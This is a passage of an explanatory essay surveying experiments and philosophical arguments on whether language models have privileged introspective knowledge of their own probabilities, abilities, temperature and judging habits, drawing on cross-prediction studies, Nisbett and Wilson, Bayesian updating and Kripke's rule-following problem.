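The researchers also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", which it had to answer with 1 or 2. They calculated a second number, ΔMeta, by measuring how much more probable one answer was than the other and averaging over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any bias toward answering "1". If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows another model's.

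However, this would also happen without introspection. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers will tend to fit its own probabilities best. Song and colleagues therefore measured how similar each pair of models was, and checked whether a model's answers fit its own probabilities better than similarity alone would explain. They tested 21 openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including copies of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. These copies are about as similar as separate models get.

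The models did well on the grammar questions with both methods, so they understood the prompts. But their answers to the prompts correlated only weakly with the probabilities, never above .25, even within a single model. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly more closely than they matched those of a near-identical copy. Once the researchers accounted for similarity between models, the models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less closely than expected.

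The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the models had to say which of two words better continues a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

The null result was carefully controlled, but the prompts were about English, not about the model. A model that could report its own probabilities might have no reason to use them when asked which sentence is better English. Song and colleagues chose such questions because linguists use them to study people's implicit knowledge of grammar, and for that purpose the result is worrying. It is weaker evidence about what a model could report if asked for its probabilities. The researchers also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

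### A shared sense of which questions are hard

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about their own abilities. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the model had to say yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as the Wikipedia passage containing the answer.

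Moran and Whiting first wanted to know whether the models agreed about which questions were hard. Counting matching answers would be misleading, because a model that answers yes to almost everything and one that rarely does may still rank the questions in the same order of difficulty. The researchers therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model answers yes when its hidden score for a question is above that model's cut-off, and no otherwise. The statistic estimates how well two models' hidden scores agree, whatever their cut-offs.

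Moran and Whiting then looked for common scales that could explain these correlations. A single scale accounted for 55% of the variation among the models on general knowledge and 48% on academic subjects. The models mostly seemed to judge difficulty similarly but differ in how hard a question has to be before they say no. But on contracts, the two largest scales were nearly equal, at 36% and 31%, and on the easier mathematics benchmark, the largest accounted for only 25%. They treat their results for mathematics and programming as exploratory because the data did not fit the method's assumptions.

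The shared sense of difficulty was not very accurate either. On general knowledge questions, it correlated at .59 with their actual difficulty. When Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that some models got right and others got wrong, the correlation fell to .23. So the models could recognise very easy and nearly impossible questions but were much worse at judging the difficulty of those in between.

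These results leave open whether a model knows anything about its own abilities in particular. Moran and Whiting tested this with a measure they call pairwise calibration. It shows whether, when two models differ in confidence, the more confident one does better. Here is an invented example with eight questions:

| Question | Can A answer it? (A's view) | A's result | Can B answer it? (B's view) | B's result | Did the more confident model do better? |
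|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | right | yes | right | equally confident |
| 3 and 4 | no | wrong | no | wrong | equally confident |
| 5 | yes | right | no | wrong | yes |
| 6 | yes | wrong | no | right | no |
| 7 | no | right | yes | wrong | no |
| 8 | no | wrong | yes | right | yes |

Model A's confidence matches its own results on six of the eight questions, but it matches B's results equally often, so these matches alone don't show self-knowledge. When the models differ in confidence, the more confident one does better twice and worse twice, so their pairwise calibration is zero. If A had been right and B wrong on question 6, and the reverse on question 7, the more confident model would have done better all four times, and pairwise calibration would be 1. Each model's confidence would then match its own results on all eight questions and the other's on only four, which is no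 better than chance.

To calculate this, Moran and Whiting subtract B's confidence from A's on each question (counting yes as 1 and no as 0) and do the same for correctness. They then compute Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree that runs from −1 to 1. The logic is easiest to see with covariance, a simpler measure of how two quantities vary together. If c stands for confidence and r for being right, then

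cov(c_A − c_B, r_A − r_B) = cov(c_A, r_A) + cov(c_B, r_B) − cov(c_A, r_B) − cov(c_B, r_A).

The first two terms on the right measure how well each model's confidence fits its own results, and the last two measure how well it fits the other model's results. If the fit is equally good in both cases, the terms cancel. In the table above, each term is 0.125, so the total is zero.

The real figures were also close to zero. Average pairwise calibration was .037 on general knowledge and .025 on the harder mathematics benchmark, only slightly above chance. Even this small amount can arise without self-knowledge. Suppose a strong model says yes to easy and medium questions, and a weak model only to easy ones. Whenever their confidence differs, the strong model is the confident one, and it usually does better, though both may be using the same scale of difficulty. When Moran and Whiting compared only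 models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one.

There, average pairwise calibration was .072, and it did not shrink when the models were equally good. This was because the prompt asked for a brief explanation before the yes or no, and models trained to reason step by step often used this space to solve the problem, then reported how it went. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one model without that training, where the median was .129. It was not statistically significant between two reasoning models or between two models without the training.

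Moran and Whiting count this as calculation, not self-knowledge. I can find out whether I can solve a crossword clue by solving it, but that saves no time and tells me little about tomorrow's crossword. Their reading leaves something unexplained, since we might still expect two reasoning models that both attempted a problem to differ in how sure they were afterwards. One possible reason is that a wrong solution often looks as convincing to the model that wrote it as a right one.

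The main weakness of the study is its coarse measure of confidence. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both say yes. There are also signs that models' explanations contain information that their yes or no leaves out. Moran and Whiting wrote a simple program that looked at the wording of the question and counted features of the model's explanation, such as words like "maybe" and "wait". On three of the six benchmarks, the program predicted whether the chosen model would be right better than the model's own yes-or-no judgements did, even when they asked it 20 times. On contracts, the program gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 79% of the time. The model's own judgements managed 47%, which is slightly worse than guessing. (The wording of the question alone gave 66%, so the explanation was only part of the program's advantage.)

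Training a model to predict its own accuracy doesn't necessarily make it better at this than other models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, after such training, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which of Llama's answers were right.

### Models that predict themselves better than others can

The best-known evidence against this view dates from 2024, when Binder and colleagues introduced cross-prediction. In this test, two models train on the same record of one model's behaviour, and each then predicts how that model will behave. If the model predicts itself better than the other model does, it is probably using information that the record doesn't contain.

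For example, the researchers recorded how Llama 70B responded to short prompts, such as a request to continue a series of numbers. They then fine-tuned it on 30,000 questions and correct answers about its own responses. A typical question was what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same questions and answers about Llama. They then tested both models on types of prompt that were not in the training data, without letting them write out any reasoning first.

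| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so Llama's lead in the first row can't come from general ability. More training data didn't close the gap. In a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

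In the follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change that behaviour. The new training data contained no questions about the model. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the predictions had come from a memorised record of the model's behaviour, they would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

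The same study also found that the trained models could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy either. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The sycophancy test is the closest the study came to the example judge's problem, because a user would want to know about such a leaning.

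Researchers have since disagreed about how far the finding extends. Song and colleagues object that the two models in each comparison differ in many ways, and that Binder and colleagues controlled for similarity only by giving them the same fine-tuning data. Li, Guo and colleagues found a large self-prediction advantage with hints, as the previous section described. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and neither model was better at predicting itself.

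*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of its own behaviour helps a separate model predict what the first will do next. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Access to their own chain of thought may account for some of this advantage in reasoning models, but it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a chain of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, calls the overall results on privileged access mixed.

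### Self-prediction without training

Binder and colleagues had to train their models, which leaves open whether models know anything about themselves before that training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this with Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 items in four tasks. In the first, a model predicts a particular word in its own response. In the second, it predicts which option it will choose after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. In the third, it identifies which of several similar prompts produced a given response. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess it.

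The researchers also had each model predict the other models. On average, models were better at predicting themselves. The p-value was 0.021, meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance about two times in a hundred if there were no real advantage. The result counts against the view that models have only generic knowledge, particularly because it needed no fine-tuning.

However, the researchers did not control for similarity between models, and Song and colleagues show how similarity alone can produce such an advantage. The clue task also provides little evidence, since nearly every model scored above 90%. The difficulty of the word task is uncertain. The main text says models had to predict any of the first ten words of a response, while the appendix says the first three, which should be easier.

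Naphade and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 has hidden access to its longer-term behaviour, because its forecast of what it would choose after reasoning was much closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. But when they looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a forecast made it spread its attention over more of the prompt. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.) They suggest that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma.

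If so, the forecast may be better because the model has read the dilemma more carefully, not because it knows anything about itself. A careful reader could forecast another model's choice just as well. The researchers could have tested this by asking GPT-5.2 to reason first and then forecast another model's choice.

An earlier benchmark gave much less encouraging results. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models which words they would associate with a target word, whether they would refuse a request, and which questions they would find hardest. Guessing gives 50% on each test. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got only 63% on the associations. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32% on refusals, well below guessing. Most models' errors on this test came from predicting a refusal and then answering. Larger models scored about 70% at ranking difficulty, and smaller ones about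 60%. But general knowledge about hard questions would help most on this test, and Ezra and colleagues did not check whether other models could rank the questions equally well.

### Why the results differ

Training explains some of the disagreement. Before fine-tuning, Binder and colleagues' models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common response, and Song and colleagues tested only models without such fine-tuning. But Introspect-Bench found an advantage without it, and *Would this change your answer?* found no advantage even in models that had been fine-tuned.

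Model size explains even less. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in cross-prediction, against about 17 for Llama 70B, so very weak models may lack the ability altogether. Above that level, there is little sign that larger models do better. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not predict themselves significantly better than the smaller models did. The difference was .02, with enough uncertainty to allow for a modest improvement. The largest models that Song and colleagues tested showed no self-advantage.

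Models tend to find the same questions hard, which can also hide private information a model has about itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Probes that used a different model's activations did about as well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed were usually signs that the other would too. When the researchers looked only at questions that just one of the two models got right, a model's own activations predicted its correctness on factual questions about 5% better than the other model's did. In mathematics, they still had no advantage.

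This is probably because a model's success on a factual question depends on whether it has stored that particular fact. Moran and Whiting found almost no private knowledge in what models *said* about their abilities, even on general knowledge questions. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose, but their results are consistent if models have some private information about what they know and don't use it when they answer yes or no. The information could then be useful to a model that had learned to report it.

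Binder and colleagues suggest a more ambitious explanation, self-simulation, in which a model may predict its response by partly computing it. Asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", it might first compute "Fuji" internally and then read off the "u". No other model computes its responses in quite the same way, so none can do this equally well. Self-simulation would explain why the predictions changed when the behaviour did, and why they failed for stories, which a model can't compose before producing its first token. Moran and Whiting's reasoning models did something similar in writing when they solved mathematics problems to find out whether they could. Binder and colleagues offer self-simulation as speculation and did not examine the internal computation.

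Self-simulation would count as privileged access, but it doesn't require a model to know any general fact about itself. A man can work out whether he would laugh at a joke by imagining someone telling it, without having any opinion about his sense of humour. In the same way, the example judge could predict its verdict on pair 417 without representing that it favours long answers.

Lindsey interprets the results similarly. He thinks that models model themselves better than they model others, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but he thinks this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing. Such awareness is close to what Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

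The kind of fact a model is asked to report about itself therefore seems to matter more than its training or size. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model computes its response to a single prompt when it processes that prompt, so training can teach it to report some feature of the response. But no single run contains a tendency across many situations, so they think fine-tuning can at most store a fact about the tendency for the model to look up later. This would explain why the cross-prediction results don't carry over to questions such as how often a model gives in to pressure.

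It also fits the experiment with Macbeth's flats, where models reported random weights that they had probably stored during fine-tuning. The claim that models know *only* what AI models in general are like is therefore too strong. But models also acquire habits in ordinary training, and Blandfort and Pawar found hardly any sign that they can report these. Nobody has explained the difference. Perhaps fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices gave the model a named person to attach the facts to, whereas nothing in ordinary training links a model's habits to the word "I".

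## The view that self-knowledge is inferred from evidence, as knowledge of others is

A judging model that cannot observe its own workings can still learn its habits from the record of its past judgements, just as it would learn another judge's. Some philosophers and psychologists think people come to know themselves in much the same way. If so, a model could understand its own judging without direct access to its workings, and the fact that many models predict their own behaviour poorly would matter less than it seems to.

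### Knowing yourself as you know others

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves by much the same methods as they find out about others. For example, a man can learn that he is vain by noticing that he steers every conversation back to himself, and his friends can learn it the same way, often before he does. Ryle accepted that people usually know more about themselves than others do, but he thought this was because they are well placed to observe themselves, not because they have a private source of information. His account is most convincing for traits that show over many occasions, such as vanity or a judge's leaning towards long answers.

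The psychologist Daryl Bem turned a similar idea into a testable theory. According to his self-perception theory, which he set out at length in 1972, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances, especially when their internal cues are weak. A man who wonders whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which Bem and a colleague had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, not noticing that they had changed their minds. This doesn't establish that they inferred the new opinion from having written the essay. *Dissonance and self-perception*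 argues that Bem's theory holds when people's behaviour fits their attitudes. When the two conflict, the paper favours a rival theory, on which people change their minds to relieve the discomfort of the conflict.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a broader version in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks people understand their own judgements and decisions with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others, and that this faculty works only from sensory evidence. The evidence includes inner speech and mental images, so even someone sitting still in a silent room has plenty to interpret. People interpret it so quickly that the result feels like direct knowledge. The nearest thing to inner speech in a language model is its chain of thought, but anyone with access to the text can interpret that too.

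Alex Byrne's account in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) also relies on inference, but from facts about the world instead of behaviour. To find out whether you believe that it will rain, you consider whether it will rain. Byrne's rule is "If p, believe that you believe that p." This rule would be an unreliable way to find out what your neighbour believes, because she has never heard of many things that are true. But it hardly ever fails when you apply it to yourself, because you can't conclude that p without believing it. Byrne therefore keeps a form of privileged access without a special inner sense.

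Byrne's rule could help the example judge discover what it believes, but not whether it is mistaken. To find out whether it thinks longer answers are better, it could consider some answers, conclude that the longer ones usually are better, and report that it thinks so. But to find out whether it overrates them, it would have to ask whether they are as good as it thinks, and they will seem to be. Reconsidering a wrong verdict doesn't solve this, because whatever misled the judge the first time will probably mislead it again. To learn about its errors, it needs a record of its behaviour and an answer key.

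### Stockings and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments are the best-known evidence that people infer the reasons for their choices. In one, they set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether it could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The researchers had originally been trying to study the effect of smell.)

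Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. The knit or weave of stockings seems like a better reason to prefer them than their place on a table. Similarly, a man who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

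If this view is right, an onlooker should be able to explain a person's judgement as well as that person can. Nisbett and Wilson report a test of this in which women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether she was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers never saw the file and answered only general questions, such as how much more they would like someone physically attractive.

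| Quality | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| How much they liked her | .89 | −.31 |

Both the readers and the observers knew what had affected the readers' ratings of intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated with the real effects at .98. People commonly take good academic credentials as a sign of intelligence. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports were nearly useless, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Making the judgement seems to have given the readers no advantage in explaining it.

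A serious weakness of the design is that each reader saw only one version of the file, so the experimenters could measure only the average effect of the spilled coffee on the group. If it made half the readers like the applicant more and half like her less, each reader might have known exactly how it affected her, but the averages wouldn't show this. Other psychologists later argued that the statistical tests were inappropriate, and that a reanalysis of the same data showed clear evidence of access. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the people choosing stockings may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say that their studies can't show that people could *never* report such influences accurately.

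*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment doesn't test introspection. It argues that people introspect on the decision process itself, and that researchers have confused this process with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings, hesitated and settled on the last pair, without knowing why that pair appealed to her. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people have private knowledge of their sensations, plans and focus of attention. This is a reasonable defence of human introspection, but it wouldn't be much help to people using an AI judge, because they want to know what causes its bad verdicts.

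Some earlier studies had found that people could report influences on their judgements a little better. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how heavily they weighed various factors, and their answers partly matched the weights that researchers calculated from their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were recalling what they had learned in training, and recommended checking whether a stockbroker's account of himself predicts his decisions any better than his account of the average stockbroker does. Blandfort and Pawar ran nearly the same test on AI models, asking them about themselves and about AI agents in general, and found that the models' accounts of themselves were no better.

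A theory about plausible causes can't explain why models partly succeeded in reporting Macbeth's random weights. If the models inferred these weights, they must have done so during fine-tuning.

### What a judge can learn from twenty checked verdicts

Inference is more promising when the judge has a proper record. Suppose that it starts out believing that it is right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it had seen 18 correct verdicts and 2 wrong ones. Someone then checks 20 new verdicts, chosen at random, and finds that only 12 are right. The judge adds the new counts to the old:

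(18 + 12) / (20 + 20) = 30 / 40 = 75%.

This is Bayesian updating with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible accuracy is. After the update, there is a 95% chance that the judge's accuracy is between about 61% and 87%.

The result depends on how firmly the judge held its first belief. If that belief had carried as much weight as 180 successes and 20 failures, the same evidence would have lowered the judge's estimate only to 87%. If it had carried a tenth of the weight it had in the original example, the estimate would have dropped to 63%, close to the 60% in the checked sample. A judge that is right 90% of the time would get 12 or fewer out of 20 right in only about one in 2,400 samples, so a judge that barely lowered its estimate would need a very good reason for its confidence.

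The judge has now learned a general limit. It should expect about 250 errors in its next 1,000 verdicts, not 100. This could change whether it sends its verdicts to a person for review. Suppose that reviewing a verdict costs $1 and always catches an error, and that an uncaught error costs $5. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%. The judge's estimate of that chance has risen from 10% to 25%, so it should now send every verdict for review, which wasn't worthwhile before.

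But the system still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong. As far as it can tell, each has the same 25% chance of error, so it has to spend $1,000 on reviews to avoid an expected $1,250 in errors. If it could pick out the doubtful verdicts, it could avoid most of the errors for much less.

The same kind of inference can narrow down where the errors are if the record contains more detail. Suppose that 8 of the 20 checked pairs involved computer code, and that the judge was right on 3 of them. It was right on 9 of the other 12. If it divides its original belief equally between the two groups, giving each 9 successes and 1 failure, its estimates become:

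| Kind of pair | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code | (9 + 3) / (10 + 8) | 67% |
| Everything else | (9 + 9) / (10 + 12) | 82% |

This is more useful, because the judge can check whether a new pair contains code before it gives a verdict. But the evidence is weak, because even if code made no difference, the judge would do as badly as this on the code pairs about one time in nine. The judge also had to think of sorting the pairs by code, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would probably not have thought of sorting their choices by position.

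Language models face two further difficulties. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that they train on each problem separately and have no persistent memory, which makes it hard to see how they would learn general patterns about their own reasoning. They would therefore usually need someone to collect the record and show it to them. The essay also argues that models have little reason to treat the word "I" as referring to themselves, since nearly all the first-person text in their training was written by somebody else. A model could draw the right conclusion about the judge in the record and then fail to apply it to its own next verdict. (Whether models do learn from their failures in practice is a question for experiments.)

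### Guessing the temperature

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of inference should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) say in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that it can count. They call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their definition is compatible with theories on which people interpret themselves as they interpret others.

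In Comșa and Shanahan's first example, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described how it had written it. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan think the description mostly imitates what human writers say about their work, so it doesn't count as introspection.

Their second example concerns sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the temperature T determines how much the differences between scores matter:

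probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If one token scores 2 points higher than another, it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, 7 times as likely at 1, and 4 times as likely at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce stranger text. The user sets the temperature for each conversation, and the model has no direct access to it.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal example of introspection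 because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They say they chose the examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the model was right.

They also suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty in a similar way, by answering a question several times in private and checking how much the answers agree. This would let it infer how uncertain it is about that particular question, though a model can be consistently wrong.

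Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the man can correctly report whether he has a fever, and his temperature caused the reading, but nobody would say he had introspected. They propose that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

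Song and colleagues first tested whether models could report their own temperature. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about fictional creatures than about elephants.

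The researchers then compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements of it. They used only sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, which should have made the task easier. The models were no more accurate about themselves than other models were, and neither kind of judgement was better than guessing.

This is good evidence that these models had no privileged access to their temperature. It is less useful for deciding between the definitions, because Comșa and Shanahan also require reports to be accurate, and these weren't. If the models had judged temperature well from the text, and outsiders had judged it equally well, the models would have had a real ability that met one definition but not the other. Instead, the experiment mainly shows that Comșa and Shanahan's examples fail when the prompt changes.

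A model could in principle judge its own temperature better than another model could. When it rereads its sentence, it recomputes the probability of each token. If it finds many of them unlikely, its temperature was probably high. Another model would assign somewhat different probabilities and so would have worse evidence. The models in this experiment apparently made no good use of this information and judged by how creative the sentence looked.

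### Is privileged access the right demand?

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that privileged access is often considered a prerequisite of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar standard for people in 1977, under which a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who know the general situation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* defends the requirement on practical grounds. Introspection would be valuable because it could let people do without outside evaluators, and a self-report that any outsider could have produced doesn't remove the need for them.

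Privileged access is a sensible requirement for introspection, but a poor one for understanding the limits of one's judgement. A judge needs an answer key to learn how often it is right. An outsider with the same 20 checked verdicts and the same starting belief would also get 75%. If privileged access were necessary, a doctor who learned from an audit that she diagnoses a certain disease too often would not understand anything new about her judgement, because the hospital's statistician knew it first.

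How the doctor uses the audit matters more. If she remembers the result, recognises that it is about her, and is more careful with the next patient who seems to have the disease, she has learned something about her limits. The same standard seems fair for a judging model. A model can meet it after learning its accuracy from someone else, but not by merely repeating "my accuracy is 75%" because the figure is in its prompt.

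Inferred self-knowledge can be about the wrong system, a weakness that privileged access might correct. Comșa and Shanahan observe that a model given another model's conversation can continue as if it had been the speaker all along. Similarly, the example judge could mistake another judge's record for its own and lower its estimate of its own accuracy for no good reason. A judge with some independent information about how it decides might notice that the verdicts don't look like its own.

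Privileged access also matters when there is no relevant record yet. In the reversal test, a newly retrained judge that relied only on its record would describe its old leaning until someone showed it enough new verdicts. That may be too late to help much if a company has just retrained a judge and wants to know what changed.

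## Arguments that a machine could not understand its own judging

The three views so far all assume that experiments can measure a model's self-knowledge. Others think no experiment could find any such knowledge, because something about rules, minds or proofs prevents a machine from understanding its own judging. One useful way to test each of their arguments is to ask whether it would also imply that people can't understand their own.

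### One record, many rules

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the worry that no rule could settle what to do, because someone can always interpret the rule so that any given action fits it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into an argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

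x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Problem | Answer if you meant plus | Answer if you meant quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum you have ever done fits both operations. The sceptic accepts your arithmetic and lets you know everything you have done and thought, then asks which of these facts makes it true that you meant plus. The fact must also show why you *ought* to answer 125, not merely that you will.

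You might say you were following a more basic rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. She will then ask how you know that by "count" you didn't mean "quount", which gives different results for large heaps. She can ask the same question about any rule you use to interpret another rule.

The example judge has the same problem. One answer can be called "quonger" than another if it is longer and both are under 2,000 words, or if it is shorter and at least one of them has 2,000 words or more. If none of the 1,000 pairs contained an answer that long, a judge that favours longer answers and a judge that favours quonger ones could have left the same record. Part of the problem is ordinary uncertainty, which an experimenter can reduce by testing the judge on some very long answers. But testing would not answer Kripke's question of what makes the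 word "longer" mean longer and not quonger when the judge reports "I favour longer answers".

### What the judge would do

An obvious reply is that what you *would* say matters as well as what you have said. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and you can be disposed to answer 125 even if no one has asked. On this account, you meant plus because you were disposed to give sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three objections: people's dispositions are finite, they include dispositions to make mistakes, and they describe what people will do without implying what they should do.

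A person's dispositions to add don't cover every number, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian, who sides with the sceptic on this point, answered that the glass could break there without changing its nature. But a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers, and we can learn little about her now from what she would do with such a brain.

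This objection is weaker against a language model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of different inputs it can receive is finite. If someone turns off the randomness in its choice of words, its weights already determine which answer the judge would pick from every pair it could receive, including pairs with answers of more than 2,000 words. A rule that differed from "longer" only for answers too long to fit would not change any verdict the judge could give.

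Mistakes are harder to explain. Suppose that a woman always forgets to carry, so that she gives 28 for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, she has made no mistake and is correctly following some other rule. Jared Warren proposes counting only the stable dispositions people have in normal conditions, such as when they aren't drunk or exhausted. Critics reply that no list of normal conditions can exclude every strange rule without assuming what she means.

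David Lewis had a different solution. He thought that adding is more natural than "quadding" because someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big. In his view, this makes adding a better candidate for what people mean. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

A judge's description of its own habits doesn't depend on solving these problems. "I tend to choose the longer answer" is a claim about a disposition, so facts about the judge's dispositions can make it true. Whether a particular choice is wrong depends on the answer key, not on a rule that the judge privately intended. The sceptic can still ask what gives the judge's words their meaning, but the same question applies to anyone's words.

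### What happens inside

Knowing a system's internal mechanism can rule out many of the rules that fit its behaviour. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its behaviour may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat". If every cat in the pictures has both features, we can't tell from the network's answers which rule it uses. But an experimenter could find out by covering the ears, or by tracing which feature produces the answer inside the network.

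The paper calls mere conformity a weak kind of knowledge and contrasts it with explicit representation, in which a system consults a stored rule. For something in between, it turns to the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Roughly, Davies requires that the system treat the cases a rule covers alike because of a common internal cause, not by coincidence. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock is a good candidate, since removing a few frequencies destroyed its performance on the whole task.

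*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that many philosophical disputes about neural networks depend at least partly on this kind of evidence. It warns against sweeping claims of principle that no experiment could refute.

Kripke's sceptic would reject an appeal to the machine's mechanism. Kripke considered the suggestion that a calculator's workings embody addition. He replied that a calculator is also finite and can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended. So the mechanism can show which rule a machine's behaviour depends on, but not which rule it *ought* to be following.

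### The sceptic's case against everybody

The argument applies equally to people. Boghossian points out that it relies only on features of meaning or content, not on who or what has the content. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he found in Wittgenstein.

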